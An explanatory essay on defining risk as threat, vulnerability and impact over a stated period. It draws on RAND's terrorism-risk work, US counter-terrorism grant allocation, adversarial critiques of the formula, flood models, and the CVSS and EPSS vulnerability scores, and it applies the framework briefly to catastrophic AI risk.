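# Risk as threat, vulnerability and impact over a stated period, and its use in ranking catastrophic and AI risks

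## What threat, vulnerability, impact and timescale mean

Security and disaster analysts define risk as the harm expected from a danger over a stated period, or the chance of a particular harm within that period. They usually estimate it from threat, vulnerability and impact. A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a burglar or a hostile state. Vulnerability is the chance that an attack would cause damage, and impact is the size of that damage. The timescale is the stated period, which may be thirty days, five years or a century. Governments have used versions of this scheme to divide up counter-terrorism money, and insurers have used them to price disasters. More recently, researchers have applied it to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

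Suppose a bicycle's owner leaves it outside a railway station every day. The threat is a thief, and the owner puts the chance of an attempted theft within a year at 20%, ignoring the possibility of a second attempt. The cheap lock would fail in half of all attempts, and a new bicycle costs £600. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 × £600, or £60 a year. Over a single month, the weakness of the lock and the price of the bicycle stay the same, but the chance of an attempt falls to about 1.8%, so the risk is about £5.50.

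The owner can reduce the £60 a year without catching any thieves. A lock that defeats nine attempts in ten cuts it to £12 a year. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the protection is in place. Parking indoors would lower the chance of an attempt, and riding an old bicycle would lower the impact. The owner can measure the effect of each mitigation in pounds per year.

### The RAND measures

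The fullest version of the formula comes from RAND, an American research organisation, in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a monograph by Henry Willis, Andrew Morral, Terrence Kelly and Jamison Medby. They were writing about federal security grants to cities, a field in which everyone agreed that money should follow risk and few agreed on what risk was. They gave each part a measure as well as a definition:

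- Threat = P(attack occurs), the probability of an attack on a specific target, in a specific way, during a specified period.
- Vulnerability = P(attack results in damage | attack occurs), where the upright bar means "given that".
- Consequence, their word for impact, = E(damage | attack occurs and results in damage), where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the attack might turn out.
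- Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

The multiplication follows from the rules of probability. Damage is zero unless an attack occurs and succeeds. The chance that both happen is the probability of an attack times the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. Multiplying this by the average damage from a successful attack gives the expected damage.

Each measure must be defined in detail before anyone can put a number on it. RAND's example of a threat is the annual probability of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium, which specifies the target, the weapon and the period. Vulnerability depends on the target. A car bomb is more likely to do serious damage at an ordinary hotel than at a fortified base, even if both are equally likely to face one. Deaths, injuries and property damage each need their own vulnerability figure. The scheme simplifies by treating an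 attack as either a success or a failure, whereas many military analyses give a separate probability to each level of damage. The expected value also gives little information about rare, enormous losses. Multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact is less reliable when attackers adapt, since a better defence in one place may raise the chance of an attack in another.

### Two senses of "threat"

RAND uses the word "threat" in two ways. It can mean a person or organisation with both the intent and the capability to do damage, or it can mean the probability in the formula. RAND notes that intelligence agencies usually think in terms of groups of attackers, because their job is to find and stop them, while officials who allocate funding need to know which targets are in danger and from what kind of attack.

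The difference between a group that wants and is able to do harm and the probability that it attacks matters here because only the probability is defined over a period. This is how the timescale enters the formula. Vulnerability and impact are estimated on the assumption that an attack happens. They can change from year to year, as a lock rusts or a city grows, but a longer period does not by itself increase them. It therefore helps to use "threat" for the source of harm and "threat probability" for the probability of an attack within the stated period.

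Threat is the only one of the three factors that is stated over a period, and it is also the hardest to estimate. RAND judged it to be probably the greatest source of uncertainty, since intelligence, history and expert opinion support only crude estimates of who will attack what. By contrast, engineers can study a building's vulnerability to a blast. The difficulty of estimating threat may be part of the reason people so often leave the period out.

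Disaster specialists usually say "hazard" for a source of harm that has no intent, such as a flood. Like "threat", the word can mean either the source of harm or its probability. *Risk components*, a guide from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), describes a hazard as a dangerous event in one clause and a probability in the next. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Hazards, vulnerabilities, and exposure* groups earthquakes and terrorist groups under "hazard or threat" and characterises them by their frequency and probability, among other things.

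### Scenarios, hazards and exposure

Engineers had made a similar split a generation before RAND. During public controversy over nuclear power, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that a risk analysis has to answer what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers forms a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. Vulnerability has no separate term because p already includes it. For the bicycle, the scenario "a thief takes it this year" has p = 0.1 and x = £600.

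Kaplan and Garrick used "hazard" only for something that "simply exists as a source". The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. A footnote formally defines a hazard as the set of pairs (s, x), which are the triplets without the probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick also disliked the multiplication that RAND would later adopt, and preferred to say that risk is "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has the same expected loss as one certain death, but few people would call those the same risk. They wanted a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much, and a family of curves where the chances themselves are in doubt. This describes rare catastrophes better, but it makes dangers harder to rank, as they admitted, because two curves may cross and then neither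 risk is plainly larger. An analyst can reduce the curves to single numbers and rank those, but this loses much of the information.

Disaster researchers divide risk in another way. *Disaster Risk*, on the United Nations' PreventionWeb site, gives the formula as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where exposure means the people, buildings and other assets that could be harmed. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, explain the terms with a volcano. The hazard is the eruption, with its frequency, intensity and duration. Exposure depends on how many people and buildings are within reach, and vulnerability on how badly they would fare, given such things as shelters, evacuation plans and supplies of food and water. Officials can't stop the eruption, but they can still do much to reduce the risk by refusing building permits on the slopes and planning the evacuation. Zanotti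 and colleagues apply the same division to AI systems and point out that even a minimal hazard can produce a high risk when exposure is high. This clearly applies to software that very many people use.

Hazard, as disaster researchers use the term, includes the probability of an event over a stated period, so it corresponds to RAND's threat. Exposure mostly falls under RAND's impact. Vulnerability is harder to translate, because RAND uses it strictly for the probability that some damage occurs, while disaster researchers also use it for the amount of damage.

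*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applies the disaster version to existential risk, the prospect of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, though Liu and colleagues note that this is not a mathematically valid equation and only shows how the variables relate. The hazard is the outside force that kills people, vulnerability is the weakness in human society that lets that force kill, and exposure is where the two meet. Their vulnerabilities include the world's dependence on a few staple crops, the lack of a defence against asteroids, and nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning that may be false. They sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being a biological creature, some come from inaction or carelessness, and a few are deliberate, as when a state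 accepts some danger of accidental war because a perfectly safe deterrent would not deter anyone.

Liu and colleagues' equation does not include a period. They address time separately, complaining that researchers count only discrete events that would wipe out humanity fairly quickly as existential, and so overlook risks that build slowly. They allow an exception for a handful of hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's neighbourhood unlivable, where exposure and vulnerability hardly matter and the only defence is to prevent the event.

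### Converting from one period to another

Two estimates over different periods are not comparable until somebody converts one of them. Suppose that an event has a chance p of happening in one period, and the same chance in each later period so long as it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one period without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n periods is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the event happens at some point in those n periods is

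1 − (1 − p)^n.

Conversely, if the chance over n periods is P, the chance in each period is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). When the period is a year, p is the annual chance.

One expert might warn of a 50% chance of some disaster over the next century, and another of a 5% chance of a different disaster over the next five years. A century contains twenty five-year periods, so n = 20.

| Estimate as stated | Annual rate | Over five years | Over a century |
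|---|---|---|---|
| 50% over a century | 0.69% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 5% over five years | 1.02% | 5% | 64% |

The 50% warning describes the smaller risk over any period the two warnings share, even though it sounds ten times as bad. Multiplying the 5% risk by the number of periods is nearly right for short spans, where the numbers are small, but it overstates the risk for long ones. Over twenty periods it gives 100%, while the true figure is 64%.

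All of this depends on the rate staying constant, which is a strong assumption. Without it, a 50% chance over a century could mean anything from 0% to 50% in the first five years, and a 5% chance over five years means only that the chance over the century is at least 5%. If the first expert thinks that most of the danger falls in the coming decade, the order in the table may well reverse again. Converting a number therefore adds a claim about how the danger is spread over time, so anyone doing it should ask the forecaster first.

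Harms that can recur need a different calculation, which multiplies the expected loss per year by the number of years. An owner who replaces each stolen bicycle and locks it up in the same place can expect to lose £60 a year, or £600 over ten years. Textbooks on engineering risk usually cover this kind of harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers generally express probability per unit of time, which gives risk in euros per year. The formula above is the right one for extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

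### Does a risk without a period amount to a threat?

People often say that a supervolcano or AI "poses a risk to civilisation" without stating a period. One can argue that such statements describe only a threat, not a risk. Risk is a product, and one of its factors, the threat probability, has no value until somebody fixes a period. The chance of an attempt on the bicycle is 1.8% over a month, 20% over a year and nearly 99% over twenty years. Without a period, the product has no value either, and what remains is a source of harm, perhaps with some idea of how bad the harm would be. This is what Kaplan and Garrick meant by a hazard. The argument has no known author. It is put together here from definitions that people wrote for other purposes.

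Several official definitions of risk include a time period. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, the United Nations disaster office's entry on the term, defines it as a potential loss "in a specific period of time", and PreventionWeb uses nearly the same words. The typical definitions collected in Aven (2010) include the expected loss, the combination of an event's probability with its consequences, and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, none of which mentions a period. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Zanotti and colleagues, also omits one, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Because specialists disagree on the definition, the argument for stating a period has to rest on what people need to know before they can use a risk figure.

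Some risks can be stated without a time period. Zanotti and colleagues also quote a 1983 definition from Britain's Royal Society, under which risk is the probability that an adverse event "occurs during a stated time period, or results from a particular challenge", such as an operation or a flight. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce figures for a train that carries spent nuclear fuel for a thousand miles, which put the chance that an accident gives at least one person a measurable dose of radiation at about 12 in a million per shipment. Comparing the trains with other risks does require a period, because the risk per year depends on how many trains run. A railway that ran a hundred of them a year would face a chance of about 1.2 in a thousand per year, a hundred times that of a railway that ran only one.

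A more serious objection is that "the chance that this ever happens" is a valid probability even though it specifies no period. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) lists three ways to express a likelihood. Analysts can use a frequency for repeated situations, a probability for each possible value of the frequency when it is uncertain, and a single probability of success for a "one shot" affair such as a mission to Mars. If someone says that humanity has a 10% chance of ever destroying itself with some technology, the statement gives a number and is either right or wrong about the world, so it would be unreasonable to call it only a threat.

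The objection is sound, and the strong form of the argument has to be dropped. Ranking dangers by their chance of ever happening fails because, at any constant annual probability p above zero, the chance of at least one occurrence in n years, 1 − (1 − p)^n, approaches 100% as n grows. An annual probability of one in ten thousand comes to 63% over ten thousand years and more than 99.99% over a hundred thousand. All dangers that persist at a steady rate therefore end up tied. Greaves meets this problem at the start of *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She observes that humanity cannot last for ever, since even the longest-lived species would die out when the universe ran out of usable energy, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. The catastrophe must be extinction that comes too early, which implies a date even if nobody has stated one.

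The probability that a disaster ever happens stays below 100% only if the danger fades fast enough or the opportunity for it passes. If the chance of some disaster is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the chance that it ever happens is just under 2%. Such probabilities can be used to compare the chances of failure of two designs for the same Mars mission, or to judge which of two policies gives humanity the better chance of never suffering a given disaster, but they are not enough to decide which danger to address first. For example, one danger might have a 10% chance of ever happening, all of it in the next ten years, while another has a 20% chance spread evenly over a thousand years. The second is twice as likely to ever happen, but its chance over the next ten years is only about 0.2%, which makes the first some 45 times as likely in that period. Anyone setting a budget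 for this decade needs the ten-year probabilities, which can't be worked out from the 10% and 20% totals alone.

So the claim holds in a narrower form. A statement that gives neither a probability nor a period describes a threat. Adding a probability makes it a statement of risk, but without a period nobody can rank its urgency against risks that have dates. Much public talk about AI gives neither. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the related complaint that warnings of extinction are mostly vague, with few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present systems would become a danger on that scale. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, such a warning lacks both a scenario and a probability, and gives only the consequence, x.

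### Two claims about priorities

People often say that confusing threats with risks harms priority-setting. This statement contains two claims that need different evidence.

Confusion over the word "risk" may delay decisions. People who use the word for different things can mistake their quarrel for a disagreement about facts, and keep arguing when a definition would settle it. Kaplan has a joke theorem that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. He also recalled that a committee set up by the Society for Risk Analysis in its early days spent four years trying to define "risk", then recommended that authors each define it for themselves.

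RAND found the same confusion in arguments over which American cities were most at risk. Some people meant threat, and pointed to the city that terrorists were known to prefer. Others meant vulnerability, and pointed to a nuclear power station that nobody was known to be plotting against. Others meant impact, and worried about a chemical store close to a city centre. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reports that writers on AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although the fields these terms come from distinguish them. These examples are good evidence that the confusion exists and feeds disputes, but they don't measure any delay, and risk analysts kept analysing risks during the four years the committee spent on a definition.

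The other claim is that the confusion leads people to put money and attention in the wrong places, because they rank dangers by the one part they can see, usually the threat, and overlook the parts that would change the ranking. Liu and colleagues come closest to stating this for existential risk. They argue that researchers often reduce the study of existential risks to the study of existential hazards, which narrows the range of policies considered. A government might pay for a technical fix to one spectacular hazard, believe it had done its duty, and leave the overall chance of catastrophe about the same. Liu and colleagues base their argument on the structure of the problem and on examples, and don't trace any actual budget.

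Swords's blog post *How not to think about risk* describes a company that had cleaned up a contaminated site in New Hampshire until a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted it clean enough for 245 days, which would have cost another $9.3 million, although the site was a swamp with no children nearby. Swords uses this one anecdote to argue that the agency considered the hazard but forgot exposure, so it doesn't illustrate the effect of leaving out the time period.

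A missing period could mislead people in the same way, as the two warnings in the table show. An official who reads "50%" and "5%" without noticing that the first covers a century and the second five years will unknowingly fund work on the wrong disaster first, if the rates are constant. Some recent work on AI avoids this problem by specifying a period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts separately rated the probability, severity and sector vulnerability of 24 AI risks, and identified the most severe harms for the next five years.

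The two claims also call for different remedies. If the confusion mainly causes delay, an agreed glossary would remove most of that delay. A glossary would not prevent misdirection, because a committee whose members all use "threat" and "risk" correctly can still compare an estimate for a century with one for five years. The committee would need estimates that cover the same period.

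## Counter-terrorism grants in the United States after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government merged 22 federal agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security. The department helped cities prepare for terrorism through the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which paid for planning, equipment, training and exercises. In the 2004 fiscal year, the programme divided $675 million among 50 urban areas. These grants are a better test than most of whether muddled ideas about risk misdirect money, because the amounts are public and RAND compared them with a separate estimate of the danger in each city.

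The department did not publish its full formula. It reportedly scored each area on population, infrastructure and threat, and gave those scores weights of nine, six and three. If all three scores had the same range, population supplied half of the total and threat a sixth. A related programme for the states used an even cruder formula, which first gave each state 0.75% of the money, or 37.5% across fifty states, and then divided the rest by population.

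Critics complained that the department had misjudged the risks and was therefore paying cities the wrong amounts. Some used "risk" to mean threat, others vulnerability and others impact. The formula included a rough measure of each, so each group could object to the weight given to what it meant by risk.

How the parts are combined also matters. *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, describes three stages in how the department calculated risk for its grants. Officials at first roughly equated risk with population. Then they mostly added up scores for threat, infrastructure and population density, and later they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. Adding lets a place with almost no threat score highly. Suppose threat has a weight of three, and population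 and infrastructure have weights of nine and six. A city that scores 10 for population, 10 for infrastructure and 0 for threat gets 150 points, while a city that scores 5 on everything gets 90. Multiplying the unweighted scores gives 0 for the first city and 125 for the second.

### Grants compared with expected deaths

RAND took its estimates of terrorism risk from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers and was a partner in the RAND centre that produced the study. RMS modelled 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear weapon. Experts judged how likely terrorists were to choose each target and method in the coming year, and RMS estimated the casualties from data on where people live and work. Adding up the results for every target in a city gave the city's expected deaths per year.

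The experts' views of the threat differed, so RMS offered three outlooks. The standard outlook put the chance of at least one al-Qaeda attack within the year at 33%, and the chance of one by another foreign group at 18%. In the enhanced outlook, the al-Qaeda figure rose to 40%, and the chance that al-Qaeda would use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose from 10% to 20%. The reduced outlook left out those weapons and the other foreign groups.

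| Urban area | Population in 2000 | Grant in 2004 | Expected deaths a year, standard outlook | Reduced to enhanced outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 9.3 million | $47 million | 304 | 221 to 401 |
| Chicago | 8.3 million | $34 million | 54 | 38 to 73 |
| Los Angeles–Long Beach | 9.5 million | $40 million | 17 | 7 to 31 |
| Las Vegas | 1.6 million | $11 million | 1 | 0.4 to 2 |
| Fresno | 0.9 million | $7 million | 0.0003 | 0 to 0.001 |

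New York had about ten times as many people as Fresno and received about seven times as much money, but its expected annual deaths from terrorism were a million times higher. The grant came to about $155,000 per expected annual death in New York and about $23 billion in Fresno. Across all the areas, the share of the money differed from the share of the population by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

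RAND then merged the three outlooks into a single set of risk shares. It chose the shares that kept underestimates small, because it considered underestimating a city's risk worse than overestimating it. New York's share was 67%. If the department had followed these shares, New York would have received about $454 million, and 32 of the other areas would have received less than $70,000 combined.

These figures depend heavily on the RMS model, which covers only what RMS calls macroterrorism, meaning attacks that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or massive symbolic damage. Fresno's figure of 0.0003 therefore leaves out smaller attacks. The model's list of attack methods also omits suicide bombers and attacks on gas tankers.

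RAND tested how much such errors might matter by running thousands of simulations in which each city's true risk could be up to a hundred times higher or lower than RMS had estimated. Shares based on population matched the simulated risks not much better than random shares did. Population multiplied by population density did far better. RAND got a similar result when it started from this density measure instead of the RMS estimates. However, both starting points put most of the risk in a few dense cities, so population alone was likely to do badly in either test.

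The period is also a difficulty, because the RMS outlooks covered one year, while much of what the grants bought was meant to protect cities for longer. RAND thought the density measure might be adequate for long-term allocations, because the relative risks of cities should not change much over that time. Officials would need a detailed model such as RMS's to estimate how new intelligence or a particular countermeasure affected the risk.

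If RMS was even roughly right, the department put a good deal of money in the wrong places. This is stronger evidence of misdirection than Liu and colleagues' argument or Swords's anecdote about the swamp, because it concerns a real budget. It is weaker evidence that confusion over words was the cause, because the department might have chosen population as its measure even if all its staff had used "risk" correctly. Population is easy to measure, and officials who ran the grants a few years later told the National Research Council that recipients found it a fairly acceptable approximation of risk.

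### Paying for reductions in risk

RAND regarded allocating money by risk as a second-best rule. Ideally, the department would spend each dollar where it removed the most risk. Even if New York faces more risk than Des Moines, Iowa, a dollar may remove more risk in Des Moines if the measures available there are more cost-effective. Each extra dollar in New York may remove less risk than the last, or terrorists may respond to the spending by choosing a less protected city. Nobody had the data to compare the options, so RAND used risk instead, reasoning that places with more risk probably offer more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

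This caveat can justify some departures from the risk shares, but it can't easily justify Fresno's grant, because no grant can remove more risk than a city has. On the RMS figures, ending all large-scale terrorism in Fresno would save 0.0003 lives a year. New York's grant would save as many lives by lowering that city's risk by one part in a million. The better defence of the Fresno grant is that the money had other uses. The National Research Council noted that hospital equipment bought to prepare for bioterrorism also helps in a large outbreak of food poisoning, a benefit the RMS estimate does not count.

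Successful mitigation would mean a measurable fall in expected annual harm for the money spent. The department's metrics often did not show this. In one demonstration, with invented data for part of central Chicago, officials combined expert ratings of fences, gates, guards and so on into an index. After some improvements the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78, which they reported as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The Council could not tell whether this meant that an expected loss of $1 billion a year had fallen to $690 million. It added that if the index were accurate only to within 20%, the true order of the two figures could be reversed.

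### Correlated parts and attackers who react

By 2009 the department's grant guidance defined risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, the risk consultant Cox (2008) had already objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its parts. He also argued that risks calculated this way do not add up properly across targets, and that the scores do not show how best to spend a defence budget. RAND had acknowledged part of the problem with adding risks together, since a nuclear attack on one target in a city would change the risk to everything else within range of the blast.

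A correlation between threat and vulnerability can reverse a ranking if an analyst averages each separately. In a hypothetical example, a successful attack on either of two buildings would kill 100 people. The first building has guards in half of all years. Nobody attacks it in those years, though an attack would have a 20% chance of success. In the other years, the chance of an attack is 40%, and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. The analyst averages these figures to get a threat probability of 20% and a vulnerability of 50%, and so estimates a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 deaths a year. The second building has a 25% chance of attack every year and a vulnerability of 50%, so its risk is 12.5 deaths a year and it ranks first. But the first building loses 0.4 × 0.8 × 100, or 32 lives, in an average unguarded year and none in a guarded one. Its true average is 16 deaths a year, so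 it should rank above the second.

The error comes from estimating the parts separately. Vulnerability is estimated on the assumption that an attack occurs, and attacks on the first building occur only in unguarded years, so its vulnerability should be 80%, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. The National Research Council agreed that, in principle, analysts could estimate the parts to reflect such links and still multiply them. Feedback, where a change in one part alters another, is a harder problem. If the owner of the first building hires guards for every year, the attackers may turn to the second, which would make its 25% estimate out of date.

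Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the attacker learns something before choosing a target. There are two possible attacks, and both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either defend one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or defend both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The defences do not change the chance of success, and the attacker cares only about success.

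Under a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should put all its resources into stopping B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that B goes ahead and succeeds, and a 40% chance that the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Without any defence, the expected deaths are 0.6 × 1,000,000 from B plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 from A, or 720,000 in total.

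Defending B alone saves 900,000 lives if the attacker chooses B and none if the attacker switches to A, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending both lightly saves 800,000 lives in either case, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The split defence saves 36,000 more lives on average, even though B remains the more likely target.

The result depends on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox also consider one attacker who learns nothing useful, and another who can find out whether each attack would work and prefers A if both would. Their figures give the following expected deaths.

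| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns about B | Attacker learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker learns nothing, the conventional advice is right, and defending B results in half as many expected deaths as splitting the defence. A defender who does not know which column applies can compare the worst cases, which are 342,000 deaths for defending B and 144,000 for splitting. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedge when the attacker may know things the defender does not.

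They also mistake a lower threat for a lower risk. They describe the last column as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, because an attacker who finds that neither attack would work gives up, and the chance of any attack drops from 100% to 72%. But every attack that does happen then succeeds, so the risk rises. Without a defence, the expected deaths are 720,000, which is more than if the attacker had learned nothing, and even the best defence leaves 144,000 instead of 60,000.

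Attackers may also read the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine a published list of five attacks, ranked by likelihood. A terrorist who expects strong defences against the top two, and little chance of success with the bottom two, picks the third. Publishing the ranking has then made it wrong, a problem that earthquake forecasts don't have because earthquakes don't respond to them.

Past success rates can also mislead. In another of their examples, elite teams succeed in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary teams succeed in 5% and 10%. Type B is about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of team. But elite teams have nearly always chosen A and ordinary teams have mostly chosen B, so 46% of all type A attacks have succeeded, compared with 11% of type B. A defender who does not know that there are two kinds of attacker would naturally strengthen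 the defences against A. If that pushes attackers towards B, those who switch will be about twice as likely to succeed.

### The reply from Ezell and colleagues

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

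Ezell answered the criticism in a letter, which Brown and Cox (2011) quote and dispute in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Ezell also called the examples toys and said there was no proof that the methods behind them would scale up to real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

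The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict attacks. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than chance on such questions. Ezell pointed to a military system for predicting crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a simple model could come close to the target largely by assuming that existing conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict, so its accuracy is little help in preventing one.

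Brown and Cox are right that a counterexample disproves a general claim, but their counterexamples do not show how often the formula has led the department to a worse decision than another method would have. Nor do they rule out every use of the formula. In the two-target example, an analyst who allowed for the attacker's research could enter a 60% threat and 100% vulnerability for B, and a 40% threat and 30% vulnerability for A. The formula would then give the correct 720,000 deaths. Finding those inputs requires a model of how the attacker decides, which Cox had recommended in 2008. In such models, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against that response.

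### Why floods are easier

The National Research Council judged that dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence was a sound way to organise information, but that multiplying the three was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It described the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which use the same multiplication, as near the state of the art. It found none of the department's methods for other risks yet adequate for supporting decisions.

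If a levee deteriorates, the flood risk behind it rises, but heavy rain becomes no more likely. Analysts can therefore estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence separately and multiply them. For a flood, the threat is the chance in any year that the river's flow exceeds a given level. The vulnerability depends on how high the water rises at that flow and whether the levee holds. The consequence is mainly the damage to buildings on the flood plain.

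Flood analysts also have better evidence. Records of a river's flow may cover 50 to 100 years, and traces of ancient floods in the landscape can extend them. Modellers can compare their predictions with what later happened, and they usually know roughly how uncertain their estimates are. The uncertainty can still be large. The Council reported that a factor of three to ten is common even in mature fields. Estimates of deaths are harder to check, because only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 had killed ten or more people.

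Even for floods, threat, vulnerability and impact are not completely independent. Better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails. Changes in the climate or the land upstream may also make past flood frequencies a poor guide to future ones. But these changes happen slowly, while a terrorist can switch targets as soon as a new barrier goes up.

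### The grant formula in 2010 and after

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the department that runs the grants, was using only part of the formula at the time of the Council's review. It set vulnerability at 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff and time to assess them all. This treated every attack as certain to succeed. It also meant that a city's vulnerability score would not fall if the city used its grant to make attacks harder, so the formula could not reflect the programme's main kind of success.

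In most of these programmes, FEMA gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%. In some it cut the weight of threat to 10%, so that the rankings would depend less on assumptions about which attacks to expect. The Council thought that officials probably applied the weights to the logarithms of the parts. The score would then be T^0.2 × (V × C)^0.8, and doubling the chance of an attack would double the true risk but raise the score by only about 15%. The Council considered this an unacceptable way to deal with uncertainty and wanted the department to state how little it knew about the threat. Since population dominated the consequence score, the result was close to using population in place of risk, much as RAND had found for 2004.

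The Council urged the department to replace "Risk = T × V × C" with "Risk = f(T,V,C)", which means only that risk depends somehow on the three parts. *Definition of Risk*, an undated page in FEMA's current online training, defines risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, then presents multiplying them as "a widely used approach". The 20% and 80% weights applied to the grants of about 2010. The method had already gone through three stages by then, so the weights may not reflect how FEMA divides the money today.

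## Choosing which software flaws to fix first

The officials who shared out counter-terrorism grants had few attacks to learn from. Companies deciding which software flaws to fix have more data, because attackers try to break into computers every day and sensors record many of the attempts. Analysts can rank the flaws on one date and check which ones attackers used over the following month.

Security specialists use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a program, which differs from RAND's use of the word. The American non-profit MITRE publishes known flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and added 25,068 in 2022. Owners usually fix a flaw by installing a patch, an update from the software's maker, but they cannot install every patch at once. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research on hundreds of companies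 in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws a month. A quarter fixed less than 6.6%.

### What a severity score measures

Most organisations have ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high" and scores of 9.0 or more as "critical". FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Most people see the base score, which describes the flaw itself and stays the same after publication.

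Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas for version 3. The exploitability part multiplies four numbers. They reflect whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The impact part starts from the possible loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which it combines as

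1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).

If the flaw gives no access beyond the component that contains it, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 to get the impact score, adds the exploitability score and caps the total at 10. An impact score of 5.9 and an exploitability score of 3.9 give 9.8.

This calculation does not include whether anyone will attack. A flaw that is easy to exploit and gives an attacker full control of the machine scores 9.8 even if no criminal ever exploits it. In RAND's terms, the score combines part of the vulnerability with a generic impact and omits the threat. It also covers no stated period, so it cannot be a probability of attack.

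The system's own specification states clearly that the base score does not reflect overall risk, as *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) points out. Some organisations treated it as a measure of risk anyway. The payment card industry's rules required companies to fix every flaw that scored above 4.0, and in 2019 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal agencies to fix those rated high or critical. This is better evidence of confusion than the city grants, because the specification had warned against this mistake.

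### A forecast for the next 30 days

Jacobs and colleagues designed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to supply the missing part, which they called the threat. Their first version estimated the chance that attackers would use a flaw within 12 months of its publication. It used 16 facts about each flaw, such as who made the software and whether anyone had published attack code. Of the 25,159 flaws in the study, attackers had used 3.7% within that period.

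Users found a one-year forecast impractical because most of their decisions concerned the next round of patches. The second version forecast the next 30 days instead, with new scores every day. The third version, the subject of the 2023 paper, was trained on 1,477 variables and 6.4 million records of attempted attacks between July 2016 and December 2022.

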